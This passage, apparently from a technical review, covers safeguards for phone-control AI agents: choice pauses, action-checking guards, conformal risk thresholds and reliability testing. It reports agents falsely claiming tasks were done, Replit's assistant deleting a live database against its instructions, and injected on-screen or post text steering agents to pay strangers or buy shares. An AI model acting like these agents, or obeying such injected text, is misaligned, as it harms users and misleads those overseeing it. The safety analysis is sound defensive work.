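Users can't correct a choice if they don't know the agent made one. In *Morae*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2025) first had four blind and low-vision people use a web agent for a week. The agent reported 484 tasks as completed, but only 189 of them were. It had failed to carry out 113 of the others. In the remaining 182, the request was incomplete or several options fitted it, and the agent picked one without asking. For instance, it chose one of several equally cheap sparkling waters without mentioning the other flavours. Follow-up interviews about a sample of tasks showed that in 95% of these situations, participants hadn't realised there was more than one valid option.

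The agent Morae pauses at such points. At each step, a language model writes questions about possible ambiguities, such as whether several products match the request, and answers them from the screen and the earlier actions. Two yes-or-no values determine what happens next. A is 1 if any answer reveals an ambiguity, and I is 1 if the agent has collected enough information for the user to make an informed choice.

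- Morae first carries out any actions needed to reveal the options, such as sorting products by price.
- If A = 1 and I = 1, it pauses and shows the options as buttons or fields.
- If A = 1 and I = 0, it gathers more details before asking.
- If A = 0, it continues.

Peng and colleagues tested Morae's pauses on 256 tasks, half of which required a pause. About 60% of Morae's pauses were correct, and it made about 70% of the necessary pauses. For OpenAI's Operator, both figures were 59%. Because Morae was more cautious, it succeeded on 45% of the tasks that required no pause, compared with 56% for Operator. If 60% of pauses are correct, a user who gets 100 prompts a day answers about 40 that are unnecessary or badly timed.

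Ten other blind and low-vision people then attempted nine tasks with each of three agents. They completed 5.5 on average with Morae, 3.9 with Operator and 2.6 with the basic agent from the field study, and all ten preferred Morae. They spent 129 seconds per task with Morae and 87 with Operator. Most of the extra time went on making choices, and they made more choices that matched their preferences.

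The missed pauses are a reason not to use Morae's method as the only safeguard. It checks for unclear preferences, but a clear action can still be harmful. If a shop sells only one brand of eggs, the user has nothing to choose between but should still approve the purchase. A phone agent could combine choice and approval in one prompt by showing the available cars with their prices and treating the user's selection as approval to order that car.

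### What carries over from blind and low-vision users

A11y-CUA compares how people and agents do 60 everyday tasks on a Windows computer. The eight sighted participants completed 99% of the tasks, in 92 seconds on average, and the eight blind and low-vision participants completed about 85%, in 211 seconds. The blind and low-vision participants waited for the screen reader to finish and repeated an action to make sure it had worked, a habit that Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues call "verify-before-commit". This took time but prevented mistakes.

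The agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was less careful. It completed 78.3% of the tasks with a mouse and keyboard, 41.7% with only a keyboard, and 28.3% with a magnified screen. In all three conditions, it often did everything except the last step, such as pressing "Save" or "Apply". Newer models would probably do better, but the drop in the keyboard-only and magnified-screen conditions suggests that developers may make an agent less reliable by having it work the way its user does. It may be more practical to let the agent use its own method and describe its progress in a form the user can follow. The participants wanted something similar, with clear narration, easy undo, and an agent that takes over routine steps when asked.

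Neither study selected participants for motor impairment, and both used computers instead of phones. The problem of missing choices should also affect switch users, because one who isn't watching is just as unaware of the other sparkling waters. Explicit confirmation that an action worked should also help them. The studies' times don't apply to switch users, because they can often see the result at a glance but need much longer to select an answer. They would therefore benefit more from fewer buttons than from more narration. Peng and colleagues note that users with motor impairments would need customised controls.

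### Calling a person during unattended tests

Nobody approves anything during a nightly test run, but the system can alert a person on call. That person might need 15 minutes to wake up, log in and read the record. An agent that acts every three seconds would take 300 more actions in that time, so it has to stop before the system sends the alert.

Most problems don't justify waking anyone. If 1% of 1,000 nightly tests sent an alert, the person on call would get ten and would probably soon start to ignore them. A stuck run can end as inconclusive. An alert makes sense when damage may already have spread beyond the phone, for instance through an order placed from a live account. If nobody answers, the affected account should stay locked until morning.

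The simplest rule for important actions is not to schedule them. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* gives this advice for the browser agent, because a user who is offline may be unable to stop an unintended task. A test team can follow it by running the few tests that need a live payment during the day, when a tester is there to approve them.

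## Automatic checks before an action is executed

A guard is a separate program that checks each action an agent proposes before the phone executes it. If it stops only the risky actions, the user gets fewer prompts and is less likely to approve them out of habit. A guard also works during a nightly test run, when nobody is available to answer prompts.

Most guards share a basic design. The agent proposes an action, such as tapping "Pay", and the guard examines it together with the user's request and the current screen. The guard then executes the action, blocks it, or refers it to the user or another program. The guard doesn't change the agent, so a developer can add one to an agent that somebody else built.

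An action is easier to judge once its result is on the screen, but by then a payment has gone through, so a guard has to predict what a tap will do. *Safeguarding Mobile GUI Agent via Logic-based Action Verification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that this can be as hard as choosing the right tap. The guard can miss a harmful action, or it can interrupt a safe one (over-intervention). Neither error rate is very informative without the other, because a guard that blocks everything never misses a harmful action.

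### Rules derived from the request

VeriSafe Agent, the guard that Lee and colleagues built, turns the user's request into logical rules. If the user wants a table at restaurant R before 7 pm today, the main rule is roughly

restaurant = R ∧ date = today ∧ time < 19:00 ∧ table available → reserve

GPT-4o writes the rules for the agent's actions once, at the start of the task. To check them, one model translates them back into plain language and another compares the translation with the original request. While the agent works, the app reports what each proposed action would change. For example, it may report that selecting 8 pm would set the time to 20:00, which would break a rule that forbids that time.

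On an ordinary step, VeriSafe only issues a warning when it finds a mismatch, because the mismatch may be temporary. For example, a basket that should end up with three apples may first hold one, then two. If any condition is unmet before a critical action such as "Reserve", VeriSafe blocks the action and gives the agent a list of the unmet conditions.

Lee and colleagues tested VeriSafe on 300 instructions in 18 apps. Half matched a recorded series of actions and half didn't. VeriSafe classified 94.3% correctly, or 98.3% when it could use suitable conditions stored from earlier tasks. In the latter case, it missed one mismatch and raised four false alarms. On 25 difficult tasks, an agent completed 10 alone, 19 with VeriSafe's feedback, and 23 when VeriSafe also had the stored conditions.

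However, the researchers created these mismatches artificially by changing a detail in the instruction, for instance from top-selling books to newly released ones. The accuracy figures therefore show how well VeriSafe compares details, and it might do worse on mistakes that agents make on their own.

VeriSafe also requires each app's developer to add about five to ten lines of code for every type of information it checks. The researchers didn't have the apps' source code, so they annotated the screens by hand. Relying on developers removes much of the appeal of phone-control agents, which is that they work with unmodified apps.

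A more serious weakness is that the agent has to flag its own critical actions. If it mistakes an "Order" button for a link to a summary page, it won't flag the tap. VeriSafe can then only warn the agent, and allows the tap if the agent proposes it again. The rules might not have prevented Operator's egg purchase either, since a request to find cheap eggs doesn't mention a purchase for a rule to restrict.

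### Predicting the next screen

*SeerGuard* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses an open model with eight billion parameters and works without help from app developers. It first screens the request, then describes in words what each proposed action would lead to and labels the action safe or unsafe. Producing a written prediction takes much less computation than producing an image of the next screen, and a description such as "the payment goes through" contains what matters for safety. The check takes about 1.7 seconds per action.

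The model correctly answered 76.2% of yes-or-no questions about the next screen, compared with 83.2% for people and 72.7% for GPT-5.1.

Yu and colleagues tested the guard on 150 high-risk and 100 low-risk phone tasks. They combined the two kinds of error in a risk-cost score:

RCS = α × HC + (1 − α) × LR

HC is the share of high-risk tasks that the agent completed, LR is the share of low-risk tasks that it refused, and α is the weight on harm. With α at 0.8, SeerGuard reduced the score from 0.347 to 0.135 for an agent running on Qwen3-VL. One can calculate the underlying rates, at least approximately, from the scores at different weights.

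| | Without a guard | With SeerGuard |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk tasks completed | 43% | 13% |
| Low-risk tasks refused | 0% | 17% |
| Low-risk tasks completed | 42% | 34% |

That is a large reduction in harm, but refusing one harmless task in six is very inconvenient for someone who relies on the agent. An unsafe verdict ends the whole task, so the user would have to start again or do it by hand.

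Some of the over-intervention may come from the training data. In one example, the user asks the agent to buy a white T-shirt on Amazon, and the agent proposes tapping the checkout button. The label for this action is "unsafe", because it leads to an unauthorised payment. Confirming the payment with the user makes sense, but ending the task blocks the purchase they asked for.

### A deadline at the committing action

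A guard can also intervene too early. Suppose the user asks the agent to send money to a phone number given in a WhatsApp message, and the agent selects the wrong recipient in the payment app. This has done no harm yet, and the agent may still correct the recipient before it taps "Confirm", but it can't recover the money afterwards.

*MobileGrail* (Zhang, Li and Chen, 2026) therefore trains its guard to decide separately whether an action is unsafe and whether to block the agent. The guard labels an action unsafe only if the action itself would cause the violation, but it may block the agent earlier. It may block from the first action that the request can't explain, here choosing the wrong recipient, and must block no later than the committing action.

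MobileGrail is small enough to run on a phone, so screenshots can stay on the device. A model of that size can process only a few recent screens, and the WhatsApp message may no longer be among them. The guard therefore keeps a short written record of what the user authorised and what the agent has completed, and updates it at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested the record on 35 pairs of identical actions, one authorised by the user and one not. A version of the guard with the full record judged both actions correctly in 22 pairs, while a version without the authorisation part did so in only 7.

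MobileGrail was tested on 210 unsafe runs and 210 matching runs in which the user had authorised the operation or the harmful content was absent.

| Guard | Violations intercepted | Harmless runs blocked at least once |
|---|---|---|
| MobileGrail | 76.2% | 15.7% |
| MobileGrail, compressed for a phone | 71.4% | 14.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, in the cloud | 95.5% | 7.6% |
| OS-Sentinel, in the cloud | 39.3% | 57.1% |

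The compressed version takes a median of 4.7 seconds per action on a fast phone chip, or about a minute and a half over 20 steps. Gemini was much more accurate and took about as long, but it requires sending every screen to Google. Someone who uses an agent for banking or medical messages might reasonably accept the lower accuracy to keep those screens private, but a guard that misses a fifth of violations is not reliable enough to be the only protection.

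The unsafe runs came from simulated attacks, such as a message telling the agent to pay somebody else, so they don't show how often MobileGrail would catch an accidental wrong tap.

Timing explains much of OS-Sentinel's poor result. Sun and colleagues combined a model that judges the screen with fixed rules that look for sensitive words, card numbers and changes to system files. The system raises an alarm if either part does. On their own MobileRisk test, the best version judged 71.7% of 204 runs correctly. But MobileRisk can label a step unsafe as soon as a risk begins, even if the agent is only searching or browsing. Zhang and colleagues argue that this teaches guards to reject preparatory steps that harmless tasks also need. The system-file check, by contrast, acts too late because it detects a change only after it has happened.

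### CORA's risk score and threshold

None of these guards lets the user decide how much harm is acceptable. *CORA* (Conformal Risk-controlled GUI Agent; Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) is designed to do this by letting the user set a harm budget, the rate of harmful executed actions that the guard should stay under.

One part of CORA, the Guardian, gives every proposed action a risk score between 0 and 1, based on the request, the screen, the recent history and the action itself. It consists of AutoGLM's nine-billion-parameter phone model with a small extra layer that turns the model's internal representation z into the score

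s = σ(Wz + b)

W and b are learned during training, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. Feng and colleagues trained the Guardian on 1,588 labelled actions and weighted harmful actions three times as heavily as safe ones.

If the score is at or below a threshold τ, the phone executes the action. If it is higher, another model, the Diagnostician, examines the action and decides whether to abort the task, ask the user to confirm, or have the agent reconsider. Both models treat the user's original request as fixed, so text on the screen can't replace it.

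A score of 0.3 doesn't mean that an action has a 30% chance of being harmful. The scores only need to rank actions reasonably well, because CORA chooses the threshold by testing it on labelled actions that it didn't use in training. The method is called conformal risk control. For calibration action i, let ℓ_i be 1 if the action is harmful and 0 if it is safe. The loss is

L_i(τ) = ℓ_i if s_i ≤ τ, and 0 otherwise

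so it counts only harmful actions that the guard would execute. With n calibration actions and a harm budget α, CORA picks the largest τ for which

(Σ_i L_i(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The developer sorts the calibration actions by score and raises the threshold until one more harmful action would exceed the limit. With 1,075 calibration actions and a 5% budget, the limit is 0.05 × 1,076 − 1 = 52.8, so the guard may execute at most 52 harmful calibration actions. The table also shows what each budget permits over a 15-step task.

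| Harm budget per proposed action | Harmful executions allowed in calibration | Maximum expected harmful actions in 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52 | 0.75 |
| 1% | 9 | 0.15 |
| 0.1% | 0 | 0.015 |
| 0.05% | No threshold qualifies | – |

The extra 1 in the formula stands for the next action, which the developer hasn't seen and has to assume is harmful. It also sets a minimum budget. With 1,075 calibration actions, that minimum is 1/1,076, or about 0.09%, even if the guard executes none of the harmful ones.

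The guarantee requires the calibration actions and the next action to be exchangeable, meaning that any order of them is equally likely. If the developer also knew the outcome of the next action, they could choose the most permissive threshold that kept executed harmful actions to at most 5% of all 1,076 actions. Since the next action is equally likely to be any of the 1,076, the chance that it is harmful and gets executed would be at most 5%. CORA's actual threshold is at least as strict because it is set for the worst possible outcome of the next action, so the 5% limit holds for it too.

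### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is mathematically sound but weaker than Feng and colleagues describe. They say a 1% budget ensures that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful, but it limits harmful executed actions to 1% of all proposed actions. If the guard executed only a fifth of the proposed actions, up to 5% of the executed ones could be harmful within that budget.

The guarantee also applies per action, so the risk adds up over a task. With a limit of 1% per action, a user who delegates ten 15-step tasks a day could expect up to 1.5 harmful actions daily. Most proposed actions are harmless taps, so the rate of harm can be much higher among the few that matter. If one action in 15 is a committing action and all the harm falls on those, the 1% limit allows 15% of them to be harmful.

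Calibrating the guard on committing actions alone, with a separate budget, would make more sense. A 1% budget would then mean at most one harmful payment, message or deletion per 100 proposed, on average. Even that is too lax for payments, and a smaller budget needs many more labelled examples.

The limit is also an average over users and over possible calibration sets. A user who pays bills through the agent could experience far more harm than the limit, while users who only play music experience none. Every harmful action counts as 1 regardless of severity, so changing the ringtone counts as much as transferring the rent to a stranger.

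The exchangeability assumption is hard to meet on phones. Apps change their layouts, users install apps that weren't in the calibration data, and each action affects which screen comes next. Feng and colleagues keep all the steps of a run in the same data set, which prevents nearly identical screens from appearing in both calibration and testing but doesn't make the steps independent of each other.

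Feng and colleagues also propose giving calibration actions different weights. If a banking app accounts for 2% of the calibration data but 10% of what a user does, each banking action would count five times, unless that exceeds a set maximum weight. This helps when the mix of apps changes, but not when an app is missing from the calibration data or when an app in that data has a redesigned payment page. They acknowledge that weighting doesn't necessarily restore the original guarantee.

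The guarantee covers only harm that the annotators labeled. They judged each action from the current step, without seeing what happened next. If an agent taps "Order" a second time because the confirmation page is slow, a single screenshot might not show that the order has already gone through.

The guarantee covers the Guardian's decision to execute an action, but not what happens after the Diagnostician reviews one. In one experiment with 1,075 actions and a 5% budget, the threshold was 0.952 and the executed-harm rate was 2.42%, or 26 actions. In another with the same threshold and number of actions, the rate was 5.67%, or 61 actions, which exceeds the budget, although the number of executed actions was only about 36 higher (1,003 versus 967). The higher figures most plausibly include actions that went ahead after the Diagnostician's review. If so, nearly all the actions it released were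 harmful.

### How CORA performed

To test CORA, Feng and colleagues created the Phone-Harm benchmark, which has 150 harmful and 150 harmless tasks. In a third of the harmful tasks, the user asks for something harmful, and in another third, the screen contains text meant to mislead the agent. Only the remaining third concerns accidental mistakes, such as choosing the wrong recipient. The table compares CORA with AutoGLM, the phone agent it guards.

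| Test | Measure | AutoGLM alone | With CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone-Harm, harmful tasks | "Goal achievement" | 44.4% | 79.8% |
| Phone-Harm, harmful tasks | Harm rate | 3.6% | 4.4% |
| Phone-Harm, harmful tasks | "Over-intervention" | 1.6% | 19.2% |
| MobileRisk | Unsafe runs detected | 44.1% | 76.5% |
| MobileRisk | Safe runs flagged as unsafe | 26.5% | 53.9% |
| AndroidWorld, 20 tasks | Tasks completed | 6 | 8 |

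The rise in goal achievement doesn't mean that the agent completed more tasks. The paper's appendix defines the measure as the share of steps that the system executed, while the main text describes it as the correctness of interventions. A harmful task can also have a high share of executed steps because the guard failed to stop it.

The harm rate was slightly higher with the guard than without it. This could be chance, or the guard may have kept the agent running longer, giving it more opportunities to do harm. This test provides no evidence that CORA made AutoGLM safer. The unguarded agent's harm rate was already below 5%, so a guard that never blocked anything would have met a 5% budget.

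Other results in the comparison raise doubts about the measurements. When the researchers added a simple keyword filter to AutoGLM, the harm rate rose to 24.4%, although the filter could only block actions. For GPT-5, the reported harm rate was lower among executed steps than among all steps, which is impossible under the paper's definitions. Replicating the comparison would be more useful than analyzing these figures further.

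The over-intervention measure counts every step sent to the Diagnostician, including those where intervention was warranted. The 19.2% rate on harmful tasks therefore includes both useful and unnecessary interruptions. On harmless tasks, where every interruption is unnecessary, the rate was only 0.42%. If interruptions were independent, that rate would interrupt about 6% of 15-step tasks, a level most users could probably tolerate.

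CORA performed much worse on MobileRisk, where it detected more than three quarters of the unsafe runs but also flagged over half of the safe ones. Half of the safe runs are corrected versions of unsafe runs or similar counterparts, so they are harder to judge than ordinary tasks. They may still be a fair test for a phone agent, because a legitimate payment looks almost the same as a mistaken one.

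Completing 8 AndroidWorld tasks instead of 6 is encouraging, since a guard that blocks too much would lower the number. But a difference of two tasks out of 20 could easily be luck, and the results table lists the AutoGLM run as using a previous setting.

### Guards that share the agent's blind spots

A guard is most useful when it catches the mistakes the agent makes. Suppose an agent proposes a wrong payment in one task out of 100. If the guard misses 10% of wrong payments, independently of the agent's errors, one gets through in 1,000 tasks. But if the guard misreads amounts the same way the agent does and so misses half of the wrong payments, one gets through in 200 tasks.

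CORA's guard may miss the agent's mistakes because the agent, the Guardian and the Diagnostician all start from the same AutoGLM model. Further training makes them differ, but they may still overlook the same small label or confuse the same two buttons. Testing the guard on a different agent's mistakes wouldn't reveal this problem.

A model can apparently catch many of its own harmful actions when separately prompted to check their safety, at least if it is also allowed to refuse many harmless ones. When Yu and colleagues had an untrained Qwen3-VL model guard an agent running on the same model, the share of high-risk tasks completed fell from 43% to about 14%, almost as low as with SeerGuard's trained model. But the untrained guard refused about 29% of low-risk tasks, compared with 17% for SeerGuard.

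The guard running on the same model did worse when the agent read a post containing an instruction to buy 100 Nvidia shares. The agent proposed opening a stock-trading app, and the guard classified the action as safe. SeerGuard's trained version blocked it.

Lee and colleagues found that a second GPT-4o model reviewing actions was little help to an agent that also ran on GPT-4o. The reviewer's feedback did not help the agent complete any of the 15 difficult tasks it had failed. In some cases the reviewer rejected an action, then accepted it when the agent proposed it again.

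A guard works better if it uses different information from the agent. VeriSafe gets the reservation time from the app's code, so it can detect a time that the agent misread on the screen. MobileGrail doesn't receive the agent's reasoning, which might otherwise lead it to accept a wrong recipient. For a payment, a simple program could compare the amount and account number with those the user approved, but it would need a reliable way to read them from the app.

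#### Choosing actions with a verifier

A verifier can also choose the agent's actions instead of checking them afterwards. *V-Droid* (Dai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) extracts the possible actions from the phone's list of screen elements and adds general ones such as going back. A fine-tuned language model then scores each action by the probability it assigns to "Yes" when asked whether the action would help complete the task. The phone executes the action with the highest score.

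V-Droid uses a model to judge a limited set of possible actions, which is easier than generating one. Phone screens have only about 20 interactive elements on average, and the model produces only one word per option and can evaluate the options together, so a decision takes 0.7 seconds. V-Droid completed 59.5% of AndroidWorld tasks, which was good for a small model but is well below the best results of late 2026.

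V-Droid always executes something, even when every option scores poorly, so it isn't a guard. An action can also help complete a task without being authorised. For example, buying eggs might score highly after a search for the cheapest ones, even if the user hadn't approved the purchase. A guard that used the same verifier would add little, since the chosen action already has the verifier's highest score.

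The scores could still serve as a warning. Dai and colleagues found a strong relationship between how evenly the scores were spread over the options and whether the chosen step was correct. They used this to decide which steps human annotators should check. An agent could use the same signal to decide when to pause before a committing action, but the method would need to be tested to see how many wrong payments it catches.

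### When nobody can answer

When a guard refers a committing action to the user, silence should count as a refusal, as with an ordinary confirmation prompt. The developer also has to decide what happens to the rest of the task.

When a check blocks an action, SeerGuard ends the task immediately, which is safe but wasteful. MobileGrail instead sends the agent a description of what it must not do and lets it continue. In a test with 110 tasks that included attacks, this reduced fully successful attacks from 13 to 3 and raised completed tasks from 48 to 58. Letting the agent look for another route is therefore a good default for reversible steps.

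Repeated attempts at a committing action are more dangerous. If a guard lets through 20% of harmful actions, roughly MobileGrail's rate, and an agent tries three different ways to make the same wrong payment, at least one attempt gets through about half the time (1 − 0.8³), assuming independent errors. After one blocked payment, the agent should have to wait for the user instead of trying again. It should also have to wait if the guard crashes or loses its connection, because the action hasn't been approved.

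In a nightly test run, a blocked action should normally end the test as inconclusive. The guard also needs different rules from one on a personal phone, because a test of the "Delete account" button has to delete an account. The test guard should allow any action within the test accounts and block actions that reach real customers or real money.

Blocking a risky action can itself cause harm. Suppose a user wants to change to a later flight. The agent cancels the old booking, and the guard then blocks the new purchase because nobody confirms it, which leaves the user without a flight. When a task contains several committing actions that depend on each other, the guard should get approval for all of them before the agent executes any.

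## Demonstrating reliability before release

Guards and confirmation prompts reduce the harm an agent can do, but the developer still has to decide when the whole system is good enough to release. Suppose an agent completes all 116 AndroidWorld tasks, and its developer concludes that it is ready for people's phones. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The benchmark's tasks resemble what users will ask for.
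2. The runs are independent, so each one adds new evidence.
3. The grader notices every failure.
4. The developer releases the same system that took the test.

### Whether the tasks resemble real use

*KnowU-Bench* (2026) criticises mobile benchmarks for setting one-shot goals that specify everything the agent needs. Real requests often leave something out. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) adds that most of these benchmarks run in sandboxes, where software can reset the apps and check the result. Its own benchmark uses real phones with live accounts, changing content and incomplete requests. When Kodandaram and colleagues collected blind people's own commands to a desktop agent, the agent completed only about half of them.

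The mix of tasks matters as much as their realism. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, describe an agent that succeeds on 20% of harder tasks and 80% of easier ones. The agent averages 35% if three quarters of the tasks are harder, but 65% if only one quarter are. They point out that running the same tasks more often can't correct an unrepresentative mix.

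Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another. Some industrial teams have managed to choose test cases that matched later use. A phone-agent developer could try the same by asking future users to keep a list of their errands for a few weeks and sampling test tasks from those lists.

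### What a test without failures shows

If an agent fails with probability p on each run, it gets through n independent runs without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. An agent that fails more often than the bound would have passed the test less than 5% of the time.

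| Failure rate to rule out | Clean independent runs needed |
|---|---|
| More than 10% | 29 |
| More than 5% | 59 |
| More than 1% | 299 |
| More than 0.1% | 2,995 |
| More than 0.01% | 29,956 |

An agent that completes every AndroidWorld task in a single pass has shown only that it fails on less than about 2.5% of such tasks. Someone who delegates ten errands a day to it could still see a failure about every four days.

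An agent's true failure rate has to be well below the limit for it to have a good chance of passing. At 0.5%, it gets through 299 runs without a failure only 22% of the time, compared with 74% of the time at 0.1%. A developer can allow for bad luck by choosing a longer test that permits one failure, which takes 473 runs for the 1% limit. The exact calculation uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves.

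The developer has to choose the number of runs and permitted failures in advance. An agent with a 1% failure rate passes the 299-run test about 5% of the time. If the developer tests ten slightly different versions with this failure rate, at least one passes about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10).

### Why repeats add less than new tasks

Writing new tasks is laborious. According to *MobiBench* (2025), the programs that check AndroidWorld's 116 tasks take up 17,458 lines of code, or about 150 per task. Running each existing task five times is easier, but the resulting 580 runs still cover only 116 tasks.

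But if an agent has just succeeded at a task, it will probably succeed at it again, so a repeat is less informative than a new task. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) measures this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. If τ² is the variance of the true success rates across tasks, and q the average variance between runs of the same task, the correlation is

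ρ = τ² / (τ² + q)

Milletarì and Kundu show that, for T tasks with k runs each, the average success rate has the variance

(τ² + q/k) / T

More repeats shrink only q/k, while more tasks shrink both parts. Setting this equal to the variance of n independent runs, (τ² + q)/n, gives the number of independent runs that the test is worth:

n = Tk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

With 116 tasks, five runs each and a correlation of 0.5, n is 580/3, or about 193. Even unlimited repeats couldn't raise it above 232 (116/0.5). The formula describes the uncertainty of an average, so it is only a rough guide for tests without failures. At 193 runs, the upper bound would be about 1.5%, compared with 0.5% for 580 independent runs.

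Ignoring the correlation between runs of the same task can make a result look far more precise than it is. In a simulated example with 20 tasks and 20 runs each, Milletarì and Kundu found a standard error of 7.3 percentage points when they accounted for the correlation, but only 2.5 points when they treated the 400 runs as independent.

For phone agents, the correlation between repeated runs of the same task may be higher than 0.5. In *Coati*, Ying, Shi and colleagues (2026) ran their phone agent three times on AndroidWorld. It scored 89.7%, 87.1% and 82.8%, and solved 95 of the 116 tasks in all three passes. If the tasks' success rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption for data like these, the correlation is about 0.75, and the 348 runs carry about as much information as 139 independent ones. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted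 128 tasks eight times each. It never solved 83 of them and always solved 10, and the variation within tasks was about a third of what independent runs would produce.

Ying and colleagues also used the same names, dates and amounts in every pass. Changing these details between passes would be better than repeating the tasks exactly, but adding an appointment for Tuesday is still much like adding one for Friday.

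### Whether the grader notices every failure

If the grader misses a share g of failures, n clean runs bound only the rate of failures it detects, and the upper bound on the true failure rate is about 3/(n(1 − g)). If it misses one failure in five, 299 clean runs give an upper bound of about 1.25% instead of 1%.

MobiBench reports that its grading agreed with human evaluators 94.72% of the time, which it describes as on par with AndroidWorld's own checks. This is accurate enough to compare agents that score 60% and 80%, but not to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time, unless people also review the passed runs. A checker may also test only for the result the user requested. For example, it may confirm that a new appointment is in the calendar without detecting that the agent deleted another one.

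Relying on the agent's own reports is worse. Coati checks each claim of success against evidence it has recorded on the phone, but 16 of the 299 claims it accepted were false. Without this check, 9 of 112 claims were false. Coati failed roughly 47 of its 348 runs, so a developer who counted only the failures it reported would have missed about a third.

### Whether the released system is the one tested

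An agent's score depends on the permissions, time limits and software around the model. Ying and colleagues gave several open-source agents the same model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and held them to AndroidWorld's official step limits. Agents whose developers report around 90% scored between 59% and 78%. Most failures occurred because the agents ran out of steps, since their released configurations allow up to about 120. Some published successes relied on writing directly to apps' databases, which an agent on an ordinary user's phone can't do. Ying and colleagues developed the highest-scoring agent, so an independent replication would be useful, but their explanation is plausible.

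In Coati's AndroidWorld test, a large model decided every step, but the agent's faster configuration for everyday use leaves simple steps to a smaller model. On a real phone, this faster configuration completed all 27 runs of nine tasks. At 95% confidence, that puts its failure rate below about 10% if the runs were independent, and below about 28% if repeating a task gave no new information.

Developers also change an agent in response to the test. An earlier version of Coati scored 72.4%, and fixes based on its failures recovered nine of the failed tasks. That is a sensible way to improve an agent, but it makes those tasks a weaker measure of how the agent will do on unfamiliar ones. Littlewood and Strigini add that a fix can introduce a new fault. They see a long period of use without a failure from the fix as the only way to gain high confidence in it, so a developer who changes the agent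 has to restart the count of failure-free runs.

### Failures too rare to test for

A test with no failures can lower the upper bound on the failure rate but never bring it to zero. For the worst failures, the number of runs needed soon becomes impractical. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system that may fail at most once in a billion ten-hour flights. Its mean time to failure has to be about 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until its first failure would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

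They also consider whether a developer could fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimate that finding the last fault that must be removed would alone take at least 45,000 years. The faults that remain late in testing rarely cause failures, so each takes longer to find than the one before, and fixing it improves the software less.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion by a different route. They start with an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate and has watched it run for a time t₀ without a failure. The probability that it runs for a further time t without a failure is

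R(t) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

For t = t₀, this probability is one half. Likewise, after 1,000 correct payments, this observer should give even odds that the next 1,000 will all be correct.

A good record with earlier products is only limited evidence that a new one will be reliable enough. If a company's methods have produced five sufficiently reliable agents out of five, the same kind of reasoning gives a 6/7 chance, or 86%, that the sixth will be too. Combining test results with such a record improves the estimate, but not by the several orders of magnitude needed. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, even IEC 61508, an industrial safety standard that recommends statistical testing, includes the caveat that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

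Ordering groceries doesn't need the standards of aviation, and Butler and Finelli show that demonstrating reliability is a much smaller problem for systems that act rarely and that a developer can test quickly. At Coati's average of 172 seconds per run, the 29,956 runs needed to demonstrate a limit of one wrong payment in 10,000 would take two months on one emulator, or six days on ten.

The obstacle is finding 29,956 different and realistic payment tasks. The checks alone would need about 4.5 million lines of code at AndroidWorld's 150 lines per task. Just running the tests for a harm that should happen at most once in ten million runs, such as sending somebody's diagnosis to their employer, would take about 160 years on one emulator.

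### Limits, fault injection and the safety case

Testing alone cannot show that an agent will never do something terrible, so the developer has to make the worst outcomes impossible or less harmful. Littlewood and Strigini recommend designing the surrounding system so that nobody has to depend on near-perfect software. They cite British nuclear guidelines under which designers could never assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. Plants therefore have separate safety mechanisms.

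On a phone, the equivalent is to restrict what the agent can do. It could have no access to the user's saved cards and pay only from an account with $50 in it. It could send messages only to contacts the user has selected, and put deleted photos in a folder that keeps them for 30 days.

Instructions to the agent don't count as limits. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a company's live database although its instructions forbade it. Pan and colleagues suggest describing an agent's work as carefully as one would for a junior employee, but giving the agent no more authority than untrusted software.

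#### Testing the guard with planted mistakes

An agent's wrong payments are rare, so waiting for them is a slow way to find out whether a guard catches them. In fault injection, the developer creates the mistakes on purpose. The agent fills the basket as usual, and just before the payment, the test software introduces a fault. For example, it could

- change the recipient or double the amount
- delay the confirmation page so that the agent taps "Pay" again
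- raise the price after the user has approved it
- crash the guard or cut its connection
- send a switch press at the moment the prompt appears.

The system passes if no wrong payment goes out.

Fault injection also reduces the number of runs needed, because the probability of a wrong payment is a product:

P(wrong payment made) = P(agent proposes one) × P(guard lets it through, given that the agent proposes one)

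If each factor is at most 1%, their product is at most one in 10,000. To be 95% confident in both limits, the developer can require 97.5% confidence in each, which takes 368 clean runs per factor, or 736 in total instead of 29,956. If the agent can't meet a 1% limit, the developer can set its limit at 5% and the guard's at 0.2%. This takes 72 clean runs for the agent and 1,843 for the guard, but the guard's runs use planted mistakes, which are easy to produce.

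This calculation doesn't assume that the agent and the guard fail independently, but the planted mistakes have to resemble the agent's own. If the agent and the guard both confuse two contacts named Anna, a test with random wrong names won't reveal that shared mistake. The developer should save every wrong payment the agent proposes in earlier tests and include it among the planted mistakes.

Concentrating tests on dangerous situations is a good way to find faults. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) argues for targeting tests this way, rather than spreading them evenly, when failures are rare and serious. But the failure rate in those tests isn't the rate users will experience, so the developer also needs a sample of ordinary tasks to estimate how often dangerous situations arise.

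#### Putting the evidence together

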